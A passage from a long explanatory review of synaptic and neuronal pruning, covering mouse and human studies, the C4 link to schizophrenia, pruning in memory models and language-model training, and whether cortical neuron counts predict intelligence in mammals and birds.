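An experiment on mice shows that pruning can change while the number of neurons stays the same. Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016), in *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, studied mice without a working C4 gene. The inputs from the two eyes overlapped more in these mice than in normal mice, a sign of less pruning, but both groups had about the same number of the retinal neurons that send these inputs. The team compared only four mice of each kind, so it could have missed a small difference.

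### Can pruning happen without microglia?

Early experiments suggested that microglia were essential for pruning. *Microglia across evolution*, a 2025 review, reports that mice lacking either C3 or its receptor kept too many synapses, and the inputs from their eyes did not separate properly. Mice with a temporary shortage of microglia were also late to prune synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

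More recent experiments have challenged this. O’Keeffe, Booker and colleagues (2025), in *Typical development of synaptic and neuronal properties can proceed without microglia*, studied mice that never have microglia. At two and four weeks old, these mice had normal synapse density in the hippocampus. The inputs from their eyes had separated normally by the tenth day, even though their brains made over 95% less of the RNA needed to produce C1q. *Lifelong absence of microglia alters hippocampal glutamatergic networks* also reports normal synapse density in the hippocampus of such mice.

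O'Keeffe and colleagues point to weaknesses in the earlier methods. A drug that researchers often use to kill microglia also affects other immune cells, and complement proteins influence metabolism and blood vessels as well as synapses. *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite pruning in developing mitral cells*, another 2025 review, concludes that the early studies overstated the role of microglia.

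However, a brain that has never had microglia may have adapted to their absence. Astrocytes and the precursors of another type of glial cell also engulf synapses, so they could prune them instead. The new experiments are good evidence that mice can prune synapses without microglia, but microglia may still do much of the pruning in a normal brain.

### How many synapses do people lose?

Much of what is known about the timing of synaptic pruning in humans comes from the neurologist Peter Huttenlocher, who counted synapses in autopsied brains. In *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, he examined one layer of the prefrontal cortex in 21 brains. Synaptic density peaked between the ages of one and two, at about 50% above the adult average of 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre, then fell until about the age of 16.

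He later found that other regions finish pruning sooner. In the auditory cortex, synapse density peaks at about three months and pruning ends by age 12. In the visual cortex, density peaks at about eight months, and about 40% of the synapses are gone by age 11.

Huttenlocher could not establish when pruning ends in the prefrontal cortex, because he had only one brain from anyone between 15 and 32. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues filled some of this gap in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex* (2011). They counted dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form, in people from newborns to a 91-year-old. Their counts covered pyramidal cells in layer IIIc, which connect to other parts of the cortex, and pyramidal cells in layer V, which send signals out of it.

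In childhood, both types of neuron had two to three times as many spines per length of dendrite as in adulthood. The number fell gradually through adolescence and did not settle at the adult level until about age 30. Timing varied even within a single cell. In layer IIIc, some branches began to lose spines between the ages of seven and nine, while others showed no significant loss until 17.

| Region | What researchers counted | Age at peak | Peak relative to adult level | Age at which adult level begins |
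|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | Synapses | 8 months | About 1.7 times | About 11 |
| Prefrontal cortex, layer 3 | Synapses per volume | 1–2 years | About 1.5 times | About 16 |
| Prefrontal cortex, layer IIIc cells | Spines per length of dendrite | 2.5–7 years | 2–3 times | About 30 |
| Prefrontal cortex, layer V cells | Spines per length of dendrite | 7–9 years | 2–3 times | About 30 |

The age of 30 is approximate because the study included only 11 people between 15 months and 28 years old. But the finding that pruning continues after adolescence does not depend on the exact age.

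### Density and total number

As with neurons, the change in the total number of synapses depends on volume as well as density:

peak total / adult total = (peak density / adult density) × (volume at peak / adult volume)

The synaptic density Huttenlocher measured in the prefrontal cortex peaked at 1.5 times the adult level. At that age, the brain has at most about 80% of its adult weight. If the prefrontal cortex also has 80% of its adult volume, its total number of synapses is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the adult total, and pruning removes a sixth of them. But much of the brain's later growth is in the white matter beneath the cortex, so the prefrontal cortex may already have reached its adult volume. In that case, the total is 1.5 times the adult total, and pruning removes a third.

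Petanjek and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting spines per length of dendrite. These dendrites reach their adult length in the third year of life, so any later fall in spine density means a proportional fall in spines per neuron. Spine density in childhood is two to three times the adult level, so these cells lose between half and two-thirds of their spines.

These estimates are further apart than they look, but they measure different things. Huttenlocher counted all synapses, not only those on spines. In monkeys, pruning in the prefrontal cortex mainly removes excitatory synapses on spines and leaves the number of inhibitory synapses on the dendrites' shafts unchanged. If the same is true of humans, the number of spines should fall more steeply than the total number of synapses.

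Volume matters even more when comparing newborns with adults. Huttenlocher found that newborns' synapse density was already in the adult range, but the neocortex at birth has only about 31% of its adult volume. If the prefrontal cortex grows in a similar proportion, a newborn has about a third as many synapses there as an adult. Since the number of neurons in the neocortex barely changes, the average neuron has about three times as many synapses in adulthood as at birth, even after pruning.

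Comparing newborns with adults is therefore a poor way to illustrate pruning. If Abitz and colleagues had counted synapses in the prefrontal cortex instead of neurons in the thalamus, they would probably have found that adults had far more than newborns. The decline appears only in comparisons between adults and children old enough to have built up the surplus of synapses.

### Recent revisions

Some neurons gain synapses in one place while they lose them in another. In *Dendritic compartment-specific spine formation in layer 5 neurons underlies cortical circuit maturation*, Egashira, Ke and colleagues (2026) mapped spines across whole neurons in the mouse sensory cortex. Between two weeks of age and adulthood, most parts of the layer 5 neurons lost a moderate share of their spines. But the middle of the main dendrite kept gaining them and reached over five per micrometre, more than five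 times what earlier studies with ordinary light microscopes had found. Mice developed fewer spines there when the researchers removed their whiskers, so the gain depends partly on experience.

For their human estimates, Petanjek and colleagues counted spines on side branches and at the base of the cell, but not on the main dendrite. If human layer V cells also gain spines on the main dendrite during adolescence, their overall loss is smaller than the counts suggest. This is less of a concern for the layer III figures, because Egashira and colleagues found no such concentration of spines on neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse cortex.

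Researchers also disagree about when synapses form and are pruned. *Pyramidal cell development*, a 2014 review, contrasts macaque studies, in which synapse density peaked at about three and a half months in every area sampled, with Huttenlocher's finding that it peaks at different ages in different areas of the human cortex. The review notes that neither set of counts corrected for cell death or the growth of the cortex. In 2023, *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* reported that synapses develop on the same schedule in macaques and mice, despite the macaques' much longer childhood. If so, pruning that lasts until age 30 may be unique to humans, or spine counts and electron microscopy may give different results.

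### Pruning and schizophrenia

Schizophrenia usually appears in late adolescence or early adulthood, while the prefrontal cortex is still losing synapses. After Huttenlocher published his counts, the psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg proposed that faulty pruning might cause the illness. Autopsies have since found fewer spines on the prefrontal pyramidal cells of people with schizophrenia. They have not lost large numbers of neurons, according to *Is it possible to prevent excessive synaptic pruning in schizophrenia?*, a 2025 review. The illness may therefore involve a loss of connections that would not show up in a neuron count.

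The best-known genetic evidence comes from Sekar and colleagues. People differ in how many copies they have of the two types of C4 gene, C4A and C4B. The team used brain samples from 245 donors to work out how these differences affect gene activity, then inferred which forms of the genes were present in 28,799 people with schizophrenia and 35,986 without it. The more a form increased C4A activity, the more it raised the risk of schizophrenia.

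The statistical evidence for this link is very strong, but the effect is small. Among the four common forms, the riskiest carried 1.27 times the risk of the safest. If people with the safest form had a 1% chance of developing schizophrenia, people with the riskiest would have a chance of about 1.3%.

The team also measured C4A activity directly in brain tissue and found that it was 1.4 times as high in 35 people with schizophrenia as in 70 people without it. After the team corrected for extra copies of the gene, activity was still 1.3 times as high, so the illness itself or its treatment may also raise C4A activity.

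The evidence that C4A causes excessive pruning is weaker. Sekar and colleagues showed that C4 promotes pruning in the visual thalamus of mice, which have no exact equivalent of human C4A. Other researchers have since made mice overproduce C4A. *A vicious cycle of microglial dysfunction*, a 2026 review, reports that these mice developed almost normally at first. Later in adolescence, they had more C3 on their synapses, more active microglia and fewer spines in the prefrontal cortex, and they developed cognitive and social problems.

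Those results fit the hypothesis well, but they don't establish how people with schizophrenia come to have fewer synapses. Egashira and colleagues offer another explanation. They disabled Setd1a, a gene linked to schizophrenia, in individual mouse neurons. At three weeks, these neurons had a normal density of spines. Normal neurons then gained spines on the middle of the main dendrite. The altered neurons ended up with fewer because they failed to form these new spines, not because they pruned too many. The team found a similar failure in two other mouse models, though it examined only about five neurons per group.

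Even if a healthy brain can prune synapses without microglia, overactive microglia could still remove too many, so the dispute over microglia matters less here than it might seem.

To distinguish excessive pruning from failed growth, researchers would need to follow the same people's synapses through adolescence, before any of them became ill. Autopsies cannot do this, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies examining synaptic density* notes that age, medication and other illnesses may also affect their results. Brain scans can estimate synapse density in living people by detecting SV2A, a protein found in synapses. But *SV2A is expressed in synapse subpopulations in mouse and human brain*, a 2025 study, found that only some synapses contain it, so a weaker signal does not necessarily mean fewer synapses.

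## Why can a network work better after losing connections?

A network usually doesn't work better after losing connections than it did before. But a network that starts with too many connections and loses the weak ones can do much better than one that had the smaller number all along. Pruning therefore helps when connections use a lot of resources, as they probably do in the brain, where energy use rises with synaptic activity.

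### Storing memories on a fixed budget

Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin (1998), in *Synaptic Pruning in Development*, made this argument using an associative memory network, a simple model of how neurons might store and recall patterns. Every neuron connects to every other, and a memory is a pattern of active and silent neurons. In the simplest version, storing a pattern adds 1 to the strength of every synapse between two neurons in the same state and subtracts 1 from every synapse between neurons in different states. To recall the pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy. Each neuron adds up the signals from the others, weighted by the strengths of the synapses, and switches on or off according to the total. If the memory is intact, the network settles into a pattern very close to the original.

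All the memories share the same synapses, so they interfere with each other. Suppose the network has stored five patterns. A synapse of strength 5 joins two neurons that were in the same state in all five, so it pushes in the right direction whichever pattern the network is recalling. Its five correct pushes of size 5 add up to 25. A synapse of strength 1 joins neurons that matched in three patterns and differed in two, so it makes three correct pushes and two wrong ones, each of size 1, for a net contribution of 1. In general, a synapse's total contribution across the stored patterns is the square of its strength.

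Now take a neuron with eight incoming synapses, whose strengths are

5, 3, 3, −3, 1, 1, −1, −1

The squares add up to 56. Deleting the four weakest synapses leaves 52, or 93% of the total, while deleting four at random leaves 50% on average. Recall depends on the ratio of the signal to the noise from other memories, which is proportional to the square root of the total. The ratio therefore falls by about 4% if the weakest half of the synapses are deleted, and by about 29% if a random half are.

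Chechik and colleagues showed that if the number of synapses is limited, the best strategy is to delete every synapse below a certain strength and leave the others unchanged. If their combined strength is limited instead, it is better to also weaken each remaining synapse by the same amount.

Even the best strategy leaves this neuron slightly worse off than before. The benefit of pruning appears only in comparisons between networks with the same number of synapses. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, give formulas for the effect of each kind of deletion on the signal. If a fully connected network can store one pattern for every ten neurons, these formulas give roughly the following results:

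| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Patterns stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fully connected | 1,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| Large, fully connected | 2,000 | 4 million | 200 |
| Large, keeping the strongest quarter of its synapses | 2,000 | 1 million | 145 |
| Large, keeping a random quarter of its synapses | 2,000 | 1 million | 50 |

The large network, pruned to its strongest synapses, stores 45% more patterns than the small one with the same number of synapses. But it stores over a quarter fewer than it could before pruning. Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin's follow-up paper, *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, confirms that the best strategy when synapses are unlimited is not to prune at all.

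The table's figures are approximate because they leave out how errors spread as neurons respond to one another. Mimura and colleagues included this effect and found that the best network keeps 3.8% of its possible connections, which agrees with the simulations in the 1998 paper. Such a network has about five times as many neurons as a fully connected one with the same number of synapses.

The pruned network's advantage comes from those extra neurons, so the model doesn't support the idea that a brain improves by losing neurons, and it can't explain the neuron loss in the mediodorsal thalamus. If anything, it suggests that when synapses are scarce, they are better spread over more neurons.

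The comparison also leaves out the energy used during development. The large network in the table had 4 million synapses while it was learning, four times as many as the budget allows it to keep. Pruning is a good strategy only if a young animal can support the extra synapses for a while, perhaps because its parents feed it.

Pruning can also cause forgetting. *Overgrowth, Pruning and Infantile Amnesia* (2006), a blog post about the model, describes simulations in which the network was pruned while it was still learning. It lost its earliest memories, which depended on many neurons and so were more exposed to the deletions. Chechik and colleagues suggested that something similar might explain why adults remember so little of early childhood, though the simulations show only that this is possible.

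### How a neuron could remove its weakest synapses

The model's best strategy requires something to find and delete the weak synapses. In their follow-up paper, Chechik and colleagues showed that a neuron could do this without comparing its synapses. They assumed that synapses continually lose strength, and that each neuron compensates by multiplying the strength of all its synapses by the same factor until its total input returns to normal. Experimenters had recently observed this kind of compensation in real neurons.

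Suppose a neuron has two synapses, with strengths of 10 and 2, and each loses 1, leaving 9 and 1. The neuron then multiplies both by 1.2 to restore the total of 12, which gives 10.8 and 1.2. After another round they are at about 11.8 and 0.2, and the next loss eliminates the weaker one. Weak synapses disappear because a fixed loss takes a larger share of their strength. In the simulations where each synapse lost the same percentage instead, weak synapses had no such disadvantage, and random drift gradually erased the memories.

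In a simulated network of 800 neurons holding 200 memories, recall collapsed after only about 20% of the synapses were randomly deleted. With the compensating mechanism, the network still performed well after losing far more. Memory was best when the settings removed 40 to 60% of synapses, similar to estimated losses in several parts of the human cortex. But this optimum depends on the model's assumed limit on synapse strength, so the match is weak evidence that brains work this way.

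### Pruning quickly, then slowly

The speed of pruning can matter as well as the amount. *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks* (Navlakha, Barth and Bar-Joseph, 2015) measured the speed in a patch of mouse cortex that receives signals from a single whisker. The study used electron microscope images from 41 mice at 16 ages between 14 and 40 days, in which software identified more than 20,000 synapses. Synapse density peaked on day 19, then fell by 40% over the next ten days and by only 11% over the ten after that.

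The software missed about half of the synapses, but the team adjusted it to miss about the same share in every animal, so this should not have affected the trend much. A greater concern is that the team measured synapse density, which would also have fallen if the tissue grew.

The researchers then tested whether this pattern would be useful in a network that carries messages, such as a computer network. Their simulated network had to learn which points would send messages to which others, and it could keep only a fixed number of connections. They measured its efficiency by the average number of steps on the shortest route from sender to receiver, and its robustness by the number of alternative routes at most one step longer.

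One version of the network started with very many connections and repeatedly removed those that messages had used least. Another started with just enough connections to link every point and added shortcuts along busy routes. When both finally averaged two connections per point, the pruned network was 4.5 times as efficient as the grown one and had more than 20 times as many alternative routes.

The grown network was a weak baseline, though. A network with randomly chosen connections, which learned nothing, was about 2.5 times as efficient as the grown one. The pruned network was 1.8 times as efficient as this random network, which is a better measure of what pruning achieved.

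Pruning quickly at first and then more slowly gave the best results. In the sparsest networks, it was 20% more efficient than pruning at a constant rate and 30% more efficient than starting slowly and speeding up. Many useless connections are easy to identify early, and removing them then leaves time for messages to settle into new routes. Large cuts at the end can break routes too late for new ones to form. Navlakha and colleagues point out that a central planner would do better to collect all the data and prune once at the end. A brain has no such planner, because each synapse has access only to local information.

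The advantage was largest in very sparse networks. In networks of 1,000 points, it was clearest when each point had between two and six connections, whereas a neuron can have thousands. The model also has no inhibition, and all its connections are equally strong. It shows that early, rapid pruning can be a good way to build a network under certain conditions, but not that mice prune this way for that reason.

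### Pruning artificial networks

The parameters of an artificial neural network are roughly comparable to the strengths of synapses, and engineers have long tried to remove the unnecessary ones. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla estimated how much deleting each parameter would increase the network's error, then removed those with the smallest effect. Thirty years later, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone, given the right starting values. Finding the smaller network takes repeated rounds of training and pruning, which requires too much computation for today's large language models.

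Some researchers now prune language models during training instead. They describe the result by its sparsity, which *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) defines as

sparsity = 1 − (parameters that are not zero / all parameters)

A network with 80% sparsity has kept a fifth of its parameters.

*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 80 ways of doing this on models that started with between 58 million and 468 million parameters. The researchers first trained each model with all its parameters. They then repeatedly removed the parameters closest to zero, training the model for 100 steps after each cut, until they had removed 20, 40, 60 or 80% of them. Finally, they trained the model further at its reduced size.

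Starting to prune after 25% of the total computation and finishing at 75% was the best schedule, or close to it. When the team used half of the computation on the full-sized model, the results were worse, especially at high sparsity, because too little was left for recovery. As in the message network of Navlakha and colleagues, the model needed time to adjust after losing connections.

The study's main finding is that a model's performance depends on the average number of parameters it had during training, not the number it ended with. Researchers measure performance by loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For ordinary models that keep all their parameters, they often estimate it with the formula

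loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to the data. Jin and colleagues found that the same formula works for pruned models if N is the average over all training steps.

Suppose a model starts with 100 million parameters and ends with 20 million. On the recommended schedule, the full-sized model gets a quarter of the computation, but each of its steps is so expensive that they make up only about 10% of all steps. The pruning phase takes about 40% of the steps, with an average of 50 million parameters, and the final phase takes the remaining 50%. The overall average is

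(0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 50) + (0.5 × 20) = 40 million

The finished model should therefore perform like an ordinary model with 40 million parameters, twice its own size. But the formula implies that a model trained on the same text with all 100 million parameters kept throughout would do better. As in the memory network, pruning produces a better network than training at the final size, but not a better one than keeping every connection.

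According to Jin and colleagues, the average matters because each training step reduces the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. Pruning causes brief jumps in the loss, but the model recovers. The final loss therefore reflects the sum of these reductions, including those from early steps that used parameters later pruned.

Across 30 training runs, the formula's predictions differed from the actual loss by an average of 0.016. The average error was 0.007 for unpruned models and 0.03 for those with 60% sparsity, so the formula is less accurate for some pruned models. A larger test started with a model of 1.14 billion parameters and removed half of them. The pruned model performed almost identically to an ordinary model with the same average size. It scored 2.44 against the ordinary model's 2.46 on a measure of prediction error, and 42.42% against 42.45%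 on a set of reasoning and language tests. The ordinary model ended with 1.34 times as many parameters.

These savings are still partly theoretical. Current hardware and software can't efficiently skip parameters scattered at random through a network, so the researchers set the pruned ones to zero and still included them in the calculations. At 80% sparsity, the compute actually used could be up to five times their estimate.

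Chips can take advantage of sparsity if the zeros follow a regular pattern. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) tested one such pattern, in which two of every four values are zero, on language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It applied the pattern to the signals passing through the network, which saved computation without permanently removing any parameters but made the models slightly worse. Mixing in ordinary training steps restored their performance. These steps had to make up half of all steps for the smaller model and 78% for the larger one, which limits how much computation the method can save.

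Another approach, dynamic sparse training, starts with few connections and keeps roughly the same number, but changes which ones the network has as it learns. If this worked as well as pruning a larger network, starting with extra connections would matter less than being able to rewire. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) notes that researchers have tried the method in areas such as image recognition and robotics-style trial-and-error learning, but have explored it little in large language models.

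### How far does the comparison with brains go?

Artificial networks can lose many of their connections and keep most of their abilities, provided they lose the right ones and can continue learning. So a fall in the number of synapses during childhood need not mean a fall in ability. Neuroscience News' *Learning Depends on Refining Existing Neural Connections* reports a similar result for networks learning language, which could lose a large share of their connections without performing worse. This may only mean that the networks had more connections than they needed, though the article presents it as proof that learning depends on adjusting existing connections.

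The finding about average parameter count raises the possibility that a child's extra synapses contribute to the adult's abilities even after they are gone. Nobody has tested this in brains. Jin and colleagues' explanation depends on every active parameter being adjusted at each learning step, as happens in artificial networks, and brains may learn quite differently.

Artificial pruning is even less informative about the loss of neurons, because most methods remove individual connections but not units. In *The information theory of developmental pruning*, Scholl, Rule and Hennig (2021) examined when pruning connections eliminates whole units. They trained a network with 13 input units, 70 hidden units and 910 connections to reproduce patterns from photographs. They then removed half of the remaining connections three times, retraining the network after each cut, until 113 were left. A hidden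 unit dropped out of the network when it had no connections left.

When the researchers removed the weakest connections first, an average of 32 hidden units survived. When they removed connections at random, 58 survived. They also tried removing the connections that carried the least information, which they estimated for each connection as

p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the time that both of its units are active together. If the two units are never active together, the value is zero. The least informative connections tended to belong to the same units, so this method left only 10 of the 70. After retraining, the network still reproduced the patterns about as well as it had before pruning, and about as well as the one with 32 hidden units.

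A network can therefore lose most of its neurons with little harm if those neurons contributed almost nothing. Pruning could cause such losses, since a neuron without useful connections may die. This is one possible explanation for why the mediodorsal thalamus loses neurons, but it would need evidence that the neurons that die there had few useful connections.

Which neurons disappear matters much more in larger networks. Scholl and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits. Removing units at random quickly damaged its ability to represent the digits, even with retraining. Removing the weakest connections did not. After ten rounds, the network still had all its hidden units, and a program that used its output to identify the digits made slightly fewer errors than before. This is a rare case of a network improving on its own earlier performance, although the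 retraining after each round may have caused the improvement.

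## Are animals with more neurons more intelligent?

Animals with more neurons in the cerebral cortex tend to behave more flexibly, but there are large exceptions, and few studies have tested the link directly. The number of neurons in the whole brain is a much worse guide, since an African elephant has three times as many as a person.

Biologists used to compare brains mainly by weight, which puts elephants and whales above humans. To allow for body size, many switched to the encephalization quotient:

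encephalization quotient = brain mass / brain mass expected for an animal of that body mass

Humans have an encephalization quotient of 7 or 8, the highest of any species. But *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) notes that the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel. Capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although apes are more flexible and capable. Herculano-Houzel, who devised the fractionator, proposed that the number of neurons would be a better measure.

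### Why brains of equal size can have unequal numbers of neurons

In most groups of mammals, the cortex gets heavier faster than it gains neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group describes this with a scaling rule:

mass of cortex = constant × (number of neurons)^b

*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives b as about 1.58 for mammals other than primates and 1.09 for primates. A non-primate mammal with ten times as many cortical neurons as another therefore has a cortex about 38 times as heavy, with only about a quarter of the neuron density. Among primates, the same tenfold increase makes the cortex about 12 times as heavy and lowers density by less than a fifth.

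Neuron density falls because the neurons get larger, including their dendrites and axons. The grey matter of the cortex, which contains most of the cell bodies, has about 122,000 neurons per milligram in a mouse, 21,000 in a human and 3,700 in an elephant. The density of glia and other cells varies much less.

Primates therefore gain more neurons from a bigger cortex than other mammals do. In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) counted 549 million cortical neurons in a blesbok, a South African antelope with a 155-gram brain. A baboon's brain weighs 152 grams but has 2.9 billion cortical neurons, more than five times as many. Such differences could help explain why primates behave more flexibly than grazing animals with brains of the same size.

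The table gives fractionator counts from these studies and from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017).

| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 billion |
| Human | 1,509 | 16.3 billion |
| Giraffe (young) | 528 | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 billion |
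| Brown bear | 315 | 0.25 billion |
| Lion | 199 | 0.55 billion |
| Blesbok | 155 | 0.55 billion |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 billion |
| Dog | 86 | 0.53 billion |
| Cat | 35 | 0.25 billion |
| Raccoon | 34 | 0.44 billion |

Ranking these animals by cortical neurons puts humans first and chimpanzees second, which fits most people's idea of intelligence better than ranking them by brain mass. More surprisingly, if the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence, a brown bear should be about as intelligent as a cat, and a giraffe about as intelligent as a rhesus monkey. Predictions like these would be worth testing because they differ from those based on brain size.

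Many of the counts come from a single animal, including those for the elephant, whale, giraffe, bear, lion, blesbok and cat. One animal of each species is enough to show a fivefold difference between an antelope and a baboon, but not to rank species with similar counts. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues report that a golden retriever had more cortical neurons than their lion, but their two dogs averaged 528 million, slightly fewer than the lion's 545 million. The bear's count may be low because large carnivores have difficulty finding enough food to support many neurons, or because that particular bear was unusual.

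The scaling rules are also approximate. A version based on whole-brain mass predicts that a primate with a human-sized brain would have 24.5 billion cortical neurons, 50% more than humans have.

### How birds fit many neurons into small brains

Crows and parrots have far smaller brains than monkeys or apes but can match them on some tests. In birds, the pallium corresponds to the mammalian cortex but isn't layered like it. *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of intelligent behaviour in animals, describes the bird pallium as densely packed clusters of neurons.

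Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in 28 bird species and reported, in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The difference can be larger in the pallium. A rook's brain is about the same size as a marmoset's, but its pallium has more than three times as many neurons as the marmoset's cortex, according to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017).

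Birds also distribute their neurons differently from mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have an average of 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, while songbirds have about one. Mammals have about one cortical neuron for every four in the cerebellum. A commentary, *Bird brains*, suggests that birds evolved small, densely packed neurons because they needed to stay light enough to fly.

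Given these counts, the tiny brains of clever birds are no longer an objection to linking intelligence with neuron count, but the counts don't show that the extra neurons make the birds clever. EarthSky (2016) reported that Herculano-Houzel acknowledged the link between neuron count and intelligence was not yet firmly established.

### Do birds with more neurons innovate more?

In 2022, biologists at the University of Barcelona and other institutions published a much larger test. They collected neuron counts for 111 bird species, along with more than 4,400 published reports of wild birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. They left out owls, which are hard to observe at night, and compared the remaining 99 species.

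Bird species with more neurons in the pallium had more recorded innovations, especially new techniques. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which is less involved in learning and problem-solving, predicted innovation less well. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because birds with larger brains tend to have more neurons but pack them less tightly. For these birds, the forum commenter is therefore right that density doesn't track brain power in a simple way, but this isn't an objection to counting neurons.

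Shared ancestry can make a link like this look stronger than it is. Related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so a dozen crows and a dozen pigeons may provide little more than two independent observations. The Barcelona team's statistical model accounted for this and for how much ornithologists had studied each species. An earlier comparison by Herculano-Houzel found that primates and birds with more cortical or pallial neurons tended to do better on the detour test, in which an animal has to reach around a transparent barrier instead of straight towards the food. That comparison did not rule out shared ancestry as an explanation.

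Even in the larger study, the effect of neuron count is hard to separate from that of brain size. Absolute and relative brain size together accounted for about 80% of the variation in the number of pallial neurons, so birds with more neurons usually had larger brains. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation between innovation rate and brain size in 144 species (r = −0.05). But this was a simple correlation with no adjustment for shared ancestry, and the study did not count neurons.

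There is also no agreed test of animal intelligence, and the choice of test can affect whether brain size appears to matter. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds from 15 species. Species that were better at extracting food from an awkward place had larger brains and used more new techniques in the wild. But brain size was unrelated to how well species learned to associate a cue with food, adjusted when the cue changed, or controlled their impulses.

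Individual birds can be good at one cognitive ability and bad at another. Griffin, Guez and colleagues (2013) found in *Tracking Changing Environments* that Indian mynas who solved a feeding puzzle quickly were also quicker to learn which cue predicted food, but slower to change their behaviour when the cues swapped meanings.

Reports from the wild may also miss abilities that a species rarely needs. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* found that palaeognaths, the group that includes emus and ostriches, can innovate too, although their brains are small for their bodies.

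### Breeding fish for larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish whether extra neurons cause better performance. Breeding experiments come closer. In one, researchers bred guppies for brains that were large or small relative to their bodies, keeping three separate lines of each kind. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) examined 53 females after five generations and obtained whole-brain neuron counts from 42.

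The average guppy had about 4.3 million neurons. Fish from the large-brained lines had brains 15.4% heavier than those from the small-brained lines, with 11.9% more neurons packed at a similar density. In earlier experiments, the large-brained lines had done better at learning about numbers, navigating mazes and adjusting when a learned rule was reversed. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision probably doesn't explain the results.

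The fish studies are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between species, but they don't isolate the effect of neuron number. The large-brained fish also had more glia and other cells in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and may have had more synapses. The researchers counted neurons and tested behaviour in separate studies, so they can't tell whether the fish with the most neurons learned best.

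Brain mass accounted for only 47% of the variation in neuron number, so some fish had unusually many neurons for the size of their brains. A further experiment could test whether those fish do better than others with equally large brains, as they should if neurons matter more than size.

### Similar abilities with fewer neurons

Ravens have about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, and kea, a species of parrot, have 1.28 billion. Güntürkün and colleagues put the chimpanzee cortex at 7.4 billion, about six times as many. Yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform similarly to apes on a range of tests. If abilities depended mainly on the number of neurons, ravens should perform more like rhesus monkeys.

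Pigeons have roughly 70 million pallial neurons, about a seventeenth as many as ravens. Güntürkün and colleagues reviewed five abilities that researchers had tested in similar ways in primates, corvids (the crow family) and pigeons. Pigeons matched primates on three of them: short-term memory, judging quantities and distinguishing written words from meaningless strings of letters. For example, pigeons that had learned to rank small groups by the number of items in them could also rank larger groups, as monkeys can.

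Pigeons and their relatives did worse on the other two. Apes and corvids can track an object through a series of hidden movements, but ring doves, close relatives of pigeons, can't. Untrained pigeons also fail to recognise themselves in a mirror. Chimpanzees, orangutans and some corvids recognise themselves, although only two of five magpies did in one study.

In the three tasks where pigeons equalled primates, researchers had mostly compared them with monkeys, not apes. Chimpanzees can distinguish quantities about twice as close together as monkeys and pigeons can. So the results don't show that pigeons match apes, but pigeons did match monkeys on these tasks, even though a rhesus monkey has about 24 times as many neurons in its cortex as a pigeon has in its pallium.

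Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that neuron counts poorly predict whether an animal can master a task, but better predict how quickly it learns and how easily it applies a rule to something new. Pigeons needed far more trials than monkeys to learn the number task, and more examples than corvids to learn an abstract rule. The idea fits these results, but the team reached it after seeing them. To test it, researchers would need to predict learning speeds in species they haven't yet studied.

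Honeybees have only about a million neurons. In experiments that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, bees learned to choose whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen, then applied the rule to patterns without further training. A few vertebrates have even fewer neurons. Marhounová and colleagues cite *Danionella translucida*, a tiny fish from Myanmar whose adult brain has about 650,000.

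The bee can learn a fairly abstract rule with very few neurons, which is strong evidence that complex learning doesn't require a large number of them. This is weaker evidence that extra neurons are useless, because they may still help an animal learn more kinds of task, remember more or combine skills, and a single colour-matching test would not reveal these benefits.

### The elephant and the choice of brain region

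Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The cerebellum had 251 billion, or 97.5%. The cortex had 5.6 billion, about a third as many as the human cortex, although it weighed more than twice as much as the human cortex.

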